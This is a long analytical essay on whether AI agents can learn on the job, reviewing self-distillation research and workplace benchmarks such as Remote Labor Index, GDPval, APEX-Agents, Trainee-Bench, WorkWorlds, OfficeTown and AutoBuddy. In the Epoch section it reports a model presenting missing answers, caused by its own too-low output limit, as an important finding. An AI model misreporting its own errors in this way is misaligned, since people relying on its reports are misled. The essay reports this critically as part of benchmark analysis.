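Self-distillation was clearly the best way to get the facts into the weights, but giving the model the article worked slightly better and required no training. That comparison assumed a search that always found the right article. In a real company, having the facts in the weights could help because the agent wouldn't need to search for the carton rule at the right moment.

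Self-distillation also caused less forgetting. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on science questions, use of software tools and medical reasoning in turn, it kept each earlier skill while learning the next. With ordinary training on example answers, each skill declined once training moved on. Self-distillation took about two and a half times as much computation as ordinary training and four times as long. Its benefit also depends on how well the model learns from its context. It did worse than ordinary training with a model of 3 billion weights, but 4 points better with 7 billion and 7 points better with 14 billion.

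None of this is yet learning on the job. In the skill experiments, the teacher's context was an expert's answer to the same question, and Shenfeld and colleagues leave messier material such as user conversations to future work. The teacher can pass on only what it gains from its context. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (2026) represents this gain with a number between 0 and 1 for how far the context alone moves the model towards the desired behaviour. At 0, the teacher starts with no advantage over the student. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) points out that a large disagreement between teacher and student does not guarantee a useful lesson. If the teacher has wrongly concluded that every supplier bills by the carton, training will make the error permanent. Patel also notes that once the student has made a mistake, the teacher is scoring the continuation of an answer it would never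 have given.

He also suggests "dreaming", in which a model would build simulations of a workplace and practise in them, so that it learns more from a little real experience. He calls this much more speculative, since a company is far harder to simulate than a board game.

Changing the weights also creates practical problems. A developer could keep each customer's lessons separate by freezing the main model and training a small set of extra weights for each customer, a technique called low-rank adaptation. Transformer describes this as suitable for small changes but not for large new skills. The developer must also train the extra weights again for each new model, whereas a new model can read the old notes immediately. The computer scientist Yejin Choi, quoted in Transformer, warns that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid if a model keeps changing after release.

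### Whether something else matters more

In a reply to Patel, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed that learning on the job is very useful but thought that other weaknesses hold agents back first on most useful tasks. In software engineering, for example, he said that the agents of mid-2025 did worse than people who had three hours, usually because the agents were confused or bad at working as agents. He also argued that reinforcement learning differs only in degree from how employees learn. People notice that something went well or badly and adjust, and he thought a model could do the same. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he thought both gaps were shrinking.

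Coding agents have improved a great deal since then with frozen weights, which supports Greenblatt's view that something else was limiting them. The same progress may now make learning more important. In the invented figures for the wholesaler, the agent failed on 12 invoices because it lacked ability and on 25 because it lacked context. If better models eliminated the first 12 failures, only the 25 from missing context would remain.

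Others expect today's methods to be enough once they improve. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that aircraft fly without flapping their wings, and that large context windows, good search and capable models might likewise substitute for learning while the model's weights stay fixed. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in *Transformer*, expects further scaling alone to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

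Another possibility is specialised training. A legal software company could train a general model on legal work, then on the law of one country, and finally on the files of one firm or department. Greenblatt thought that simple training of this kind, with a little reinforcement learning, would probably solve Patel's podcast tasks, but that nobody had turned it into an easy product. Companies have begun to sell such products. According to Inc. Russia, the start-up Trajectory connects open models to a customer's work software and retrains them on feedback from its staff. It raised $45 million, which shows that investors expect demand but is not evidence that the retrained models work well. The approach should work better for a law firm with thousands of similar contracts than for an accounts department dealing with one unusual supplier.

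How well these methods can work depends on what the agent has to remember. The carton rule fits in a sentence, so a note can store it as well as the model's weights can. A note may never be enough for tacit knowledge, such as how to play the saxophone in Patel's example or the clerk's sense that an invoice looks odd. No experiment described here compares notes with weight updates on tacit knowledge.

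Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, thought that very long, reliable memory might well arrive in 2026 or 2027, but that it would not solve the problem of the first day on the job, when an agent has to become good at the obscure particulars of one workplace. He thought this would take reinforcement learning aimed at those particulars. On the first morning at the wholesaler, the agent has nothing to remember, and unless it asks about the cartons, the rule will not be in its context window, its notes or a teacher's session. But a new employee also has to hear the rule once, so better retention alone could bring an agent much closer to workplace autonomy, if it notices what to ask.

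### The forecast for 2026

Two people at Anthropic have been more optimistic than Patel. Transformer quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in August 2025 that there was some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that it would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. One co-writer of the scenario *AI 2027* gave even odds that it would be solved by the end of 2028, four years earlier than Patel, because he expected AI systems to speed up AI research.

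Public evidence from 2026 does not support Douglas's claim. In October, *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) still described agents as unable to improve reliably over long deployments and prone to repeating the same errors. In *Continual Learning Exam*, from the same month, the best performer was one of Anthropic's own models, and it left more than half of the assignments unfinished. However, Douglas set no threshold, so someone satisfied with long context windows and useful notes could say that he was partly right. AI companies may also have better methods that they have not published.

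Research on weight updates continued. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports on a study from November in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own weights. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, but the newspaper found no independent replication. Each session started from the original weights, so the improvements did not build on one another.

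## Benchmarks that hand the agent everything it needs

Some tests of professional work give the agent a written brief and all the files it needs. At the wholesaler, the agent would receive the August invoices, the matching orders, the delivery notes, Maria's rules and a line about the cartons. These tests mostly measure *C*, the agent's success with supplied context.

Three well-known benchmarks of this kind cover work outside programming. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses projects that freelancers had already completed. OpenAI's GDPval (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers office work in 44 occupations. Mercor's *APEX-Agents* (2026) contains tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, and agents must search a project's files for what they need. Brand and Burnham (2026) compared the three for the research institute Epoch AI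 in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* The table draws on their comparison and adds first and later scores.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 completed projects, mostly from freelancers | 1,320 tasks written by professionals | 480 tasks written by professionals |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Material supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs, plus web access | Many irrelevant files as well |
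| Marking | People compare the result with a professional's | People compare the result with a professional's | A language model applies a checklist |
| First top score | 2.5% (October 2025) | 47.6% (2025) | 24.0% (January 2026) |
| Later top score | 15.8% (2026) | 74% (February 2026) | 30% (February 2026) |

### Freelance projects

Most projects in the Remote Labor Index come from Upwork, a website where clients hire freelancers. Mazeika and colleagues recruited 358 experienced freelancers there and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. One project, a 3D model of earbuds with five animations, took 60 hours. Another was an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for specified instruments. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

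Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. The researchers left out projects that required talking with the client or working in a team. They also checked that the brief and files were complete and asked the freelancer for anything missing, so people had already gathered the information the agent needed before it started.

Three trained evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which a majority of evaluators accept the agent's work. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4 per cent of the time, but the evaluators rejected almost everything, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each rejected 97 per cent of the work at random would agree about 94 per cent of the time.

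In October 2025 the best of six agents, Manus, reached an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, or six of 240 projects. Those six were cheaper than average, so Manus would have earned only $1,720 of the projects' total cost of $143,991. The agents' few successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

By mid-2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached about 16 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives the original figure as 16.1 per cent, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could mark before the US government restricted access to the model. If Fable 5 had failed the other 22, its rate would have been 14.6 per cent. The Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8 per cent, which would match 38 successes in 240 projects, but it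 doesn't explain the change. The official leaderboard, Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, also gives 15.8 per cent and has no score for a later model.

Part of the rise may come from a better setup. The earliest agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. The newest have up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a graphics processor when a task needs one. A second agent also reviews the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revises it.

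But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75 per cent after the researchers had extended the time limit and installed more software. In the latest round, Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent with the same scaffolding. Better models therefore probably explain much of the gain. The comparison between these two is still uneven, because Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project to cover its higher prices, while Opus 4.8 had $50.

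### Office work with full and shortened instructions

GDPval's tasks look more like the work of an office employee. OpenAI picked mainly digital occupations from nine industries, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks. In one example from Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*, the model acts as a police firearms trainer and reports on the purchase of new rifles. In another, it acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and prepares a quotation from a client's request and a price spreadsheet. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and rate it better, worse or equally good.

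The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, equalled or beat the professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons, according to an OpenAI figure quoted in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026). By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent, winning 60 per cent of comparisons and tying 14 per cent.

An agent as good as the professionals it is compared with would score below 100 per cent on both benchmarks. If two equally good professionals competed and tied in 14 per cent of comparisons, each would win 43 per cent, and so equal or beat the other in 57 per cent. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above 57 per cent, so by this measure the missing ability (*P* − *C*) on GDPval's tasks had disappeared. On the Remote Labor Index, a second freelancer would not match the first on every project either, so parity must lie somewhere between 50 and 100 per cent. Fable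 5 is far below 50 per cent.

GDPval's result depends on how the experts judge, and Brand and Burnham note that little is known about whether those experts think like a paying customer or respond to superficial qualities. The scores also don't show how bad the losing 26 per cent were. A quotation with a slightly clumsy layout and one with the wrong price would both count as losses, though only the wrong price could cost the firm money.

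Patwardhan and colleagues also tested how much the models relied on detailed instructions by shortening the prompts, removing details such as where in the files to find particular data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse with the shorter prompts. Like the comparison between *C* and *A*, this test keeps the task the same and changes the amount of help, but it covers only a small part of the difference. The files still came with the task, and the model couldn't ask anyone what they wanted. An agent in the same position at the wholesaler would have all the invoices and rules but would have to guess that Maria wants half a page.

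Transformer found a similar pattern across occupations. Models did best when they were given a brief, a dataset and the formatting requirements. They appeared to do less well in occupations where people build up connections over time or infer what a client wants but hasn't said. But occupations differ in many other ways, so the shortened prompts are better evidence that missing instructions matter.

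OpenAI has since built GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer assignments from consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than the previous model. That gain does not show how either model compares with a professional.

### Searching a project's files

An agent in APEX-Agents has to find the relevant material itself. In one task, it must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under the European Union's privacy law. The file system contains details of the breach and articles about the law, along with an unrelated client's files and privacy laws from other places. Other projects contain duplicates and half-finished work. The agent has no web access. About 90 per cent of tasks end in a written answer.

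Gemini 3 Flash had the best score of the eight agents in the first test, with 24.0 per cent on a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 30 per cent by February 2026. These scores are much lower than the 74 per cent on GDPval. However, the two benchmarks cover different work and mark it differently, and APEX-Agents used language models to help make its tasks harder, so the difference does not measure how much having to search lowers scores.

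The scaffolding may also have held the agents back. It offered 79 tools, many of which repackaged well-known programming libraries, and the agent had to decide which to keep in its context window. Brand and Burnham suspect that a coding agent such as Claude Code would do better. To isolate the effect of searching, someone would have to rerun the same 480 tasks with only the relevant files. Hua and colleagues argue that when somebody selects the material, part of the job is already done. They treat writing a grant assessment from a prepared dossier as a different kind of work from writing one from a whole archive.

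APEX-Agents also relies on a language model for marking, which is risky for some kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier agents matched the human evaluators' rate. The judge then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 per cent. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8 and 8.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its 3D model was crude. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and inspect it, and agents are still weak at that.

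A checklist of facts is easier for a language model to apply, so APEX-Agents is probably less vulnerable to this problem. But a checklist can leave out something important. Hua and colleagues audited 25 tasks in APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, and found that in 13 of them an agent could alter data it should have preserved and still pass every test. In one task, the tests checked that a script ran and wrote a file to the right place, but not that the rows in the file matched the source.

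### Task length and what familiarity is worth

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, expresses an agent's ability as a length of time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues estimated how long skilled people need for a set of mostly software tasks and ran models on the same tasks. The models succeeded less often as the human time increased. A curve of the following form describes the relationship:

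success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *β* sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is 50 per cent. If *β* is 1 and the horizon is one hour, the model succeeds at 80 per cent of 15-minute tasks and 20 per cent of four-hour tasks. The horizon describes task difficulty in human time, not how long the model works, and a model might finish a one-hour task in three minutes.

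A time horizon can only be measured with tasks long enough for the model to fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warned in May that results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The method also works only if success rates fall as tasks get longer, and the Center for AI Safety found no such decline on the Remote Labor Index. Transcribing music can be quick for a professional but beyond current models, while some digital art or programming tasks that would take a person hours can take models minutes.

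Kwa and colleagues also compared people with different amounts of context. They gave outside contractors problems from METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain that code.

The comparison covered only a few problems at one organisation, and the maintainers may have been faster programmers in general. Still, a difference that large suggests knowing the code saves a great deal of time. METR bases its time horizons mostly on how long tasks take people who have the right skills but are new to the project. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a task that takes a newcomer two hours would take an established employee 7 to 24 minutes. An agent could therefore match a skilled newcomer on METR's tasks and still be a poor replacement for someone who has been in the job for years.

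### Whether high scores would mean automated jobs

Brand and Burnham expect agents to become more useful in practice as their scores on the three work benchmarks improve. But they argue that even very high scores wouldn't show that agents could take over whole jobs, because the tasks are too self-contained. In all three tests, the agent receives one prompt and submits one set of results, whereas an employee can ask what the client meant and revise a draft after getting comments. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply the relevant facts or let the agent find them with a web search, while an employee has to deal with several computer systems and several tasks at once.

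APEX-Agents adds a messy file system, but its tasks are still separate from the company's wider policies, processes and strategy. Brand and Burnham therefore expect agents that score highly to change how people work, as coding agents have changed programming. Employees would spend less time carrying out tasks and more time planning and delegating them and checking the results.

Their argument applies less to freelancers, who often work from a brief and know little about the client's business. An agent that could complete every project in the Remote Labor Index could do much of their work, although it would not have shown that it could talk to clients or agree on the brief. The omissions matter more for an employee's job, because they include the organisational difficulty that the audit of 522 benchmarks looked for.

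Epoch has since tested models on its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, in tasks that require them to gather context. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) marked the results against the standards for employees. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a later round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of the six models tested met the employee standard.

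Some of these failures look more like poor judgement than missing context about how Epoch works. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and still produced a cluttered chart, whereas Epoch's designer made a simple one. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of the models' output too low in a pilot experiment, so 22 per cent of the runs gave no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models.

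One task, basic chart-making, fits Brand and Burnham's prediction well. Epoch removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step but keep the rest of the job. However, Epoch is a single research institute, and Burnham helped write both the argument and the first of these two reports, so the result needs repeating at other organisations.

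### What a failure shows

The argument also has a converse. If an agent fails with the full brief and every necessary file, its failure is not an onboarding failure, since more information about the workplace would probably not have helped. Mazeika and colleagues examined the reasons evaluators gave in about 400 assessments of the first agents on the Remote Labor Index:

- poor quality in 45.6 per cent of the work
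- incomplete work in 35.7 per cent
- corrupted or unusable files in 17.6 per cent
- inconsistencies in 14.8 per cent

One video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes, and a house looked different from one view to the next. More information about the company would not have prevented either mistake. Fable 5's failures on 84 per cent of the projects are therefore mainly evidence that it lacks the ability to do the work, and we can infer almost nothing from them about how it would cope with missing context.

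A few cases are harder to classify. Some early agents worked on a Linux computer, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run, so they lacked the usual tools, like a new employee without a software licence. A freelancer may also have improved the reference work after hearing the client's comments, while the agent had only the written brief. These differences could explain some rejections, but not empty files or missing parts.

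Agents may also be quickly gaining the ability they lack. The Center for AI Safety considers operating professional software one of their weakest skills, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the newer model scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. A model that can open its own 3D design and look at it from several sides has a better chance of noticing that the house has changed. Fixing this kind of failure takes a better model, better tools or a second agent to check the work, rather than a longer instruction file.

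## Benchmarks set in simulated companies

Some benchmarks place the agent in an artificial company, with files, software and sometimes colleagues, where it must find most of the context itself. They measure something close to *A*, the agent's success when it works alone. An early example is TheAgentCompany (December 2024), which Hua and Lian describe as a simulated software company with internal websites, code repositories, chat tools and simulated coworkers. Its tasks share these systems, but each task creates or resets its own environment, so the company has no history and nothing an agent does in one task affects the next. Benchmarks from 2026 are designed to be closer to a real first day at work.

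### A simulated traineeship

Trainee-Bench, the benchmark in *The Agent's First Day*, gives the agent the role of a new intern. Its designers, from Shanghai AI Laboratory and several Chinese universities, wrote 181 task templates. Some tasks are routine, such as auditing transactions or attending a meeting, and others need more thought, such as planning an advertising campaign within a budget. A program fills each template with random names, file locations and figures, so an agent cannot pass by remembering earlier answers.

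Each task consists of a request, a set of clues and a set of checkpoints for marking. At the start the agent sees only the request. It has to search the company's files or ask people to get the clues, which are things it needs to know, such as a procedure in a manual, a password or an instruction from a colleague. Each of the 50 scenarios combines two to six tasks. Tasks have different deadlines, and a scheduled meeting can interrupt whatever the agent is doing. Some assignments come up only during a meeting, so an agent that misses the meeting won't hear about them.

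Language models play the agent's colleagues, following written instructions. One colleague is Sarah Thomas, a marketing manager, whose instructions pair likely questions with replies. If the agent asks how to plan an advertising strategy, Sarah says where the handbook is, and if it asks for the data on target users, she names the files. She may not add anything else. To get a clue, the agent has to pick the right colleague and ask roughly the right question.

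The checkpoint score for a scenario is the average share of checkpoints that the agent passes in each task:

*S* = (1 / *N*) × Σ (*c* / *C*)

*N* is the number of tasks, *C* is the number of checkpoints in a task, *c* is the number the agent passed, and the sum is over all tasks. An agent that passes three of four checkpoints in one task and one of five in another scores (0.75 + 0.20) / 2, or 0.475. Its success rate would be zero, because the success rate counts only completed tasks.

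Checkpoints can cover how the agent does the work as well as the result. In one task, the database behind the company website is almost full. The agent earns checkpoints for asking human resources who maintains the site, discussing a solution with that person and getting an authorisation code from a manager. An agent that fixed the problem without asking the manager would lose marks.

### How ten models did

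The designers tested ten models. The table shows seven of them, with the split by difficulty where the paper gives one.

| Model | Success rate | Checkpoint score | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45% | 0.72 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35% | 0.63 | 46% | 32% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 27% | 0.65 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23% | 0.59 | 37% | 8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 0.49 | 37% | 8% |
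| Grok 4 | 20% | 0.54 | 34% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 0.38 | 26% | 3% |

The paper's text still calls Gemini 3 Flash the best model, although GLM-5 is ahead in the results. Gemini's 35 per cent success rate also looks slightly too low. Its rate was at least 36 per cent in every group when scenarios were grouped by number of tasks, so its overall rate should be at least that high.

Most models did far worse on hard tasks. These contain more hidden information, but they also take more steps, and some require the agent to write an optimisation program. A breakdown by type of work suggests that the lower scores reflect both missing context and limited ability. Three of its six models, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1, had their lowest checkpoint scores on tasks that depend on finding clues in documents or asking staff. The other three did worst on tasks that require mathematical modelling.

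Gemini 3 Flash made an average of 232 tool calls per scenario, and GPT-5.1 made 62. The designers argue that reliable work in such an environment requires as many calls as Gemini made. But GLM-5 did better than Gemini with an average of 79, which weakens the argument. An agent that asks the right colleague early needs fewer searches than one that opens every folder.

Some models did worse in scenarios with more tasks. Gemini's success rate fell from 50 per cent in scenarios with two tasks to 36 per cent in those with six, and Grok 4's fell from 40 to 16 per cent. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.1 barely changed. But the two-task scenarios contain only about 20 tasks in total, so a single task moves the rate by about five percentage points.

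Even GLM-5 failed more than half of the tasks, but the paper gives no scores for human interns, so *P* is unknown. A student on her first day might also miss a meeting or fail to find the handbook. The newest models tested are from early 2026, several releases before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

### A second day with notes

Another 50 scenarios test learning, and each lasts two days. The agent gets the same kinds of task in the same order on both days, but with different names, files and figures. After the first day, it receives feedback on the checkpoints it missed, for example that it should have asked human resources who maintains the website. The agent then uses the memory framework MUSE to turn the feedback and its own record of the day into notes for the second day.

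| Model and tasks | Day 1 | Day 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all tasks | 0.42 | 0.36 | −0.06 |
| GPT-4o, easy tasks | 0.61 | 0.50 | −0.11 |
| GPT-4o, hard tasks | 0.20 | 0.24 | +0.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1, all tasks | 0.36 | 0.33 | −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-R1, easy tasks | 0.40 | 0.28 | −0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard tasks | 0.21 | 0.24 | +0.03 |

Both models did worse overall on the second day, even though they had notes on their own mistakes. The designers read the notes and found that many no longer applied, because the agent failed at a different point. At the wholesaler, an agent might overlook the 2 per cent tolerance in August and write a note about it, then apply the tolerance correctly in September but send the payment to the wrong person for approval. On easy tasks the agents made few mistakes on the first day, so they had little feedback, and the designers suspect that the few notes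 misled the agents. On hard tasks the agents collected more feedback and improved a little.

The designers compared the first day with the second, but did not compare the second day with and without notes. If the second day's files were harder, scores would have fallen whatever the notes contained. *Continual Learning Bench* avoids this problem by running each system with and without its experience. DeepSeek-R1's overall score on the second day (0.33) is also hard to explain, because it is higher than the model's scores on both easy and hard tasks.

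Trainee-Bench's designers say they picked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 for their middling performance, but in the main test only Llama 4 Maverick had a lower success rate than either. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models benefited from experience in *Continual Learning Bench*. The Trainee-Bench result is therefore better evidence that notes can do harm than that current agents cannot learn from a first day.

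### What the hints added

In the last experiment in *The Agent's First Day*, GPT-4o received written hints on some of the hard tasks. The paper's chart of results shows an average checkpoint score of 0.24 without hints and 0.48, 0.76 and 0.83 with three increasing levels of help. In the same chart, self-learning from the agent's own notes raised the score by 0.04, from 0.20 to 0.24. The highest level of human help raised it by 0.59, about 15 times as much.

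The agent probably didn't have its notes from self-learning when it was given hints, even though self-learning ends at 0.24 and the hint experiment starts there. The paper's appendix describes two of the tasks in detail and labels the runs without hints "autonomous". Those runs scored 0.31 and 0.17, which average 0.24, so the match with the self-learning result seems to be a coincidence. With hints, however, the two tasks average 0.67, 0.79 and 0.86. The first of these is well above the 0.48 in the chart, so the chart may include other tasks.

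| Help | Advertising campaign | Event planning |
|---|---|---|
| No hints | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| First hint | The correct population data: 0.62 | The valid dates and all the data files: 0.72 |
| Second hint | The right algorithm, without the correct data: 0.85 | Which data to use, and how to work out distances: 0.72 |
| Third hint | Both the data and the algorithm: 1.00 | The full strategy: 0.72 |

Some of the hints did part of the task for the agent, so the rise of 0.59 reflects more than *C* − *A*, the effect of missing context. In the advertising task, the agent had to read population densities off a set of heat maps and then choose the channels that would reach the most people within the budget. The first hint gave it the densities as numbers, which it should have been able to read for itself. The second identified the task as a knapsack problem, the standard problem of choosing the most valuable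 set of items that fits within a limit. An intern who didn't know this would be missing knowledge of optimisation rather than of the company.

The first hint for event planning was closer to supplying context, since it included the data files. But it also listed the valid dates, and the agent had failed at choosing a date from the shared calendar. After that hint, the score stayed at 0.72 no matter how much strategy the designers explained. The agent kept making calculation mistakes, so the missing 0.28 was clearly due to a lack of ability.

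The hint test shows that GPT-4o could do much more with help from a knowledgeable person. It can't show how much of the 0.59 comes from information about the workplace. A newer model that reads heat maps correctly and recognises a knapsack problem would need fewer hints.

### A company built before its tasks

Hua and Lian separate information from hints more cleanly in WorkWorlds, which compares giving an agent everything an employee can see with giving it only the files an expert selected. They finished rebuilding the pharmaceutical company before two experts turned eight real events from its past into tasks, such as assessing a product's shelf life or auditing a change of supplier. In some positions an employee can see 775 files, while the experts usually picked about nine per task. The experts could not summarise, rename or add anything, so their selection was the only hint the agent received.

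Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed 192 runs, which Hua and Lian marked against 72 criteria.

| | Everything the employee can see | Files picked by an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria passed | 68.0% | 76.7% |
| Agent read the necessary evidence | 72.8% | 90.4% |
| Criteria passed after reading it | 84.2% | 82.7% |

The first row gives *C* − *A* as 8.7 percentage points. The estimate is rough because there were only eight tasks, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.0 to 15.6. The other rows suggest that the gap exists because agents missed the right file more often when there were hundreds of extra files. The extra files did not seem to confuse agents that had read the evidence, since they did about equally well in both settings.

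A short calculation supports this. With all the files available, agents passed 84.2 per cent of criteria when they had read the evidence and 23.2 per cent when they had not. If they had found the evidence as often as they did with the experts' selections, their pass rate would have been:

0.904 × 84.2% + 0.096 × 23.2% = 78.4%

That is slightly more than the 76.7 per cent they achieved with the experts' files, so failed searches can account for the whole difference.

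Even with the files, agents failed 23.3 per cent of the criteria. If professionals would pass them all, missing ability could account for up to 23.3 points, so missing context may have caused fewer failures than missing ability on these tasks. But Hua and Lian had two reviewers check that the files contained enough evidence for every criterion, and they filled the one gap they found. The test therefore excluded any necessary knowledge that existed only in someone's head, such as the wholesaler's carton rule, and the agent had no colleagues to ask. For a company that depends on unwritten rules, 8.7 points is probably an underestimate of the effect of missing context.

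Hua and Lian also measured how much a score depends on who prepares the files. The two experts' selections improved the overall pass rate by similar amounts, 9.1 and 8.2 points. But on the same task, switching from one expert's files to the other's changed the pass rate by an average of 6.6 points. For comparison, the best and worst of the three agents were only 19.8 points apart when they had all the files. In one task, on defending a validation, agents did 13 points worse with the experts' selections than with all the files, although they found the evidence just as often. Hua and Lian suspect that the experts left out related records that would have helped the agents understand the evidence.

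Supplying the files also hid a difference between agents. Grok 4.6 gained 12.8 points when it was given the files experts had selected, while Claude Opus 5 gained only 6.2, apparently because Opus was already better at finding what it needed. An employer who compared the two using a test like GDPval would not see that advantage.

All eight tasks come from a single company. Hua and Lian spent about $18,000, including pay for about 110 hours of experts' time, which helps explain why such careful comparisons are rare.

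### Companies generated by language models

Using language models to invent the company makes it much easier to produce more tasks. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) starts from a short description of an organisation, which its software uses to create departments, staff and first documents. Language models then play the staff, who send each other requests, delegate work to assistant agents, review the results and ask for changes. One simulated firm, Juniper Financial Modelling, has 12 employees. It began with 27 files and produced another 470 over 181 simulated days.

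Wei and colleagues turned requests from 23 such organisations into 406 benchmark tasks, which have an average of 45 input files each. Language models drafted the marking criteria, and 71 professionals commented on the tasks and criteria. An agent passes a task only if it meets every required criterion.

GPT-6 Astra passed 74.4 per cent of the tasks, Grok 4.7 passed 58.4 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 50.7 per cent. GPT-5.4, an older model, passed 30.5 per cent. Astra missed at least one critical requirement in 84 of the 404 tasks that had any. Strict marking changes the order of the models. GPT-5.6 Terra met more of the criteria, by weight, than Claude Opus 5.5, but passed only 39.4 per cent of the tasks because its work more often had something missing. The pass rate is more useful than the weighted score to a manager who wants to use a document without correcting it.

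These scores are weaker evidence about onboarding than the simulated offices might suggest, because Wei and colleagues edited the requests until each was self-contained, and the agent works from a fixed copy of the files rather than inside the running organisation. OfficeTown resembles APEX-Agents in that respect. It comes closer to measuring *C*, with some searching, than *A*.

It is also unclear how closely the invented work resembles real work. Wei and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on tasks from their simulations, and its score on part of GDPval rose from 65.8 to 73.7. Professionals wrote GDPval's tasks, so the gain suggests that some of what the model learned applies outside the simulation. But its score on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, rose even more, from 42.3 to 63.6. The model may mainly have picked up general skill with tools from the stronger models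 that taught it. Wei and colleagues did not check their simulated work against real professional practice, which they leave to future research.

### Noticing what needs doing

In all the tests above, someone tells the agent what to do. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent one employee's workspace on a particular date and no request. The agent has to list what the employee still needs to do and then do it. The workspace comes from a simulation of six months of email, chat, meetings, documents and business records at one company. It includes requests that somebody has already answered, requests to other people and messages that call for no action.

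The test covers 120 tasks belonging to 44 employees. Recall is the share of real tasks that the agent lists. Precision falls when it lists something that isn't the employee's outstanding work. For each task it finds, the software checks what changed in the workspace, so an email counts only if it reached the right people. The end-to-end score is the average over all tasks, with zero for any that the agent never found. Chen and colleagues tested 17 models, including these five:

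| Model | Recall | Precision | Score on tasks found | End-to-end score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.947 | 0.905 | 0.739 | 0.698 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.975 | 0.691 | 0.698 | 0.680 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.970 | 0.947 | 0.676 | 0.654 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.989 | 0.904 | 0.548 | 0.541 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.503 | 0.321 | 0.471 | 0.234 |

Weak models overlooked much of the work. Claude Haiku 4.5 missed half the tasks and often took on requests meant for colleagues. The strongest models found nearly all the tasks and lost most of their marks while carrying them out. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly worked out which computing jobs had failed and why, but scored zero because it sent the answer by chat instead of email. It had left out the request for an email when it wrote its own task list.

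Every task in AutoBuddy begins with a written request somewhere in the workspace, so an agent that does well could find a message such as Maria's forgotten email about the August invoices. The results are encouraging for anyone who worries that agents only wait for instructions, but they don't show whether an agent would notice a problem nobody has written to it about, such as a supplier quietly doubling its prices.

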